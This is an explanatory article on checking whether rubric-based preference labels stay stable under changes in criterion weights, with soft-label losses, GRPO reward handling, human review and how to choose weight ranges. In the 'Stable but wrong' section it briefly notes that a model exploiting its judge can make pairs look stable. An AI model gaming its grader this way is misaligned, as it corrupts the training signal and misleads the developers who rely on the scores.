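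A rubric's author should likewise settle the scoring rule before studying the weights, by deciding which failures other merits may offset. Each run of the simulation can then draw a set of weights, sometimes drop a criterion, and pick one of the stored gradings at random. For each pair, the simulation gives the share of runs in which the order holds. This check takes little compute once the gradings exist, but its results depend on arbitrary probabilities set in its design. In the handbook's example, the chance of keeping all eight indicators was one in nine, and the handbook notes that it could have been larger or smaller.

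### What to do with an unstable pair

A reasonable starting rule is to use a pair's label at full strength if one response dominates the other, if the rubric's author will defend an order of importance that settles the pair, or if errors of up to 25% in every weight wouldn't reverse the preference. C over A and C over B qualify, but A over B doesn't because errors of about 10% can reverse it.

In preference training, the developer can drop an unstable pair or label it a tie. If the developer drops it, the model's preference between the two responses depends on what it learns from other pairs. A tie label pulls their relative probability back to its starting value, which suits responses the author considers equally good but not a pair whose order is unknown.

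A softer label lies between a tie and a full preference. Let p be the share of sampled weightings that put the chosen response ahead, and let m measure, as before, how far training has raised its probability relative to the other's. The loss becomes

loss = −p × log(1 / (1 + e^(−m))) − (1 − p) × log(1 / (1 + e^m))

and is lowest when the odds in favour of the chosen response are p to 1 − p. That gives 1.65 to 1 for A over B and 5.9 to 1 for C over B. A full-strength label has no such limit.

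Reinforcement learning needs a different method, because GRPO rewards individual responses, so there is no pair to drop. Averaging each response's score over the sampled weights doesn't help, because a weighted sum is linear and the average score equals the score at the average weights. If the Dirichlet parameters are proportional to the points, the average weights are the original weights, so the score doesn't change.

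Averaging wins does shrink an uncertain margin. Under the Dirichlet distribution with parameters equal to the points, C beats an average of 1.86 of its two competitors, A beats 0.62 and B beats 0.52. Normalising these rewards gives advantages of +1.41, −0.62 and −0.79, so the gap between A and B falls from 0.80 under the original scores to 0.17. However, counting wins lets a third response affect the order of two others. To avoid this, a developer could leave the rewards unchanged and give less influence to groups with many unstable pairs, though that also weakens the reliable comparisons in those groups.

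Asking a person is the only one of these remedies that adds information about the trade-off. It is more efficient to ask about the weights than to collect labels one pair at a time. If the author decides that A's combination of merits is better than B's, then

w₁ + w₄ > w₂ + w₃ + w₅

and the developer can restrict all further sampling to weights that satisfy this condition. The answer also settles C over B, because C dominates A. If the author can't decide, a tie label is justified.

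Human reviewers make mistakes too. In Lau and colleagues' study, many of the bankers who compared pairs of deliverables later acknowledged missing critical checks, such as whether key spreadsheet values came from formulas. Reviewers should therefore see the criteria on which the two responses differ, with their order shuffled and the totals hidden.

### What filtering throws away

Dropping unstable pairs could leave a dataset of easy comparisons. In the coin-toss example, the labels of 46 of the 120 pairs depend on the weights, and some of the pairs that the order settles are also close. The dropped pairs would probably be concentrated among the best responses, where correct labels are most valuable.

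Filtering also removes evidence about trade-offs. If one response omits a safety warning but meets four criteria for helpfulness, whether it ranks above a safer, less helpful response will usually depend on the weights. A model trained without any such pairs would learn that safety and helpfulness are both good, but not which to prefer when they conflict. The preferred responses in the remaining pairs would also tend to meet more criteria, which may favour longer responses.

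This objection is strong enough that dropping pairs shouldn't be the default. Soft labels keep the pair in the dataset, and a gate can settle conflicts for which the rubric's author has a firm rule. If a developer does drop pairs, it helps to compare them with the remaining pairs by topic, length, average score and the criteria on which the paired responses differ. If a category has nearly vanished from the dataset, it needs human labels.

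### Stable but wrong

A pair can keep its order under every weighting and still have the wrong label, because the judge may have misread the winner or the rubric may lack the deciding criterion. Criterion collapse, or a model that exploits its judge, can also make pairs look stable. The OECD handbook says that a test of robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index.

Lau and colleagues note that even work scoring above 95 out of 100 may not be ready for a client. Comparing scores with human preferences is more informative. When bankers expressed an overall preference between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose scores are far apart, they preferred the higher-scoring model 97.8% of the time. They did so 75.9% of the time for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores are much closer.

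Those comparisons involved score gaps, not stability under reweighting, but a developer could test both the same way. Reviewers would judge random samples of stable and unstable pairs without knowing which were which. If they agreed with the rubric no more often on the stable pairs than on the unstable ones, the filter would be removing data without making the labels more accurate. Checking some stable pairs also catches errors that reviewing only the doubtful pairs would miss.

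### Choosing the range

Every definition of stability assumes a range of weights, and choosing that range is a judgment about what matters. A beats B in 31%, 62% or 83% of draws, depending on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. Treating all weightings as equally likely is not neutral either, because it gives equal standing to views that no one involved would defend.

Using the points as Dirichlet parameters also determines how widely the sampled weights vary. If the author doubles the rubric's scale, to 10 points for correctness and 4 for a source, the relative weights and every response's score stay the same. But the sampled weights stay closer to their average, and A beats B in 67% of draws instead of 62%. The developer should therefore set the spread separately, for example by asking several experts for weights and matching the spread to how much their answers differ.

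If developers write down the range before seeing which pairs it affects, they can't adjust it later to get the result they prefer. Publishing the shares for two or three ranges also shows readers which labels depend on the choice. Calculating the smallest change that reverses a pair doesn't require a range. A developer can record how far off the weights can be before each pair reverses, and someone who trusts the weights more or less can apply a different threshold to the same numbers.
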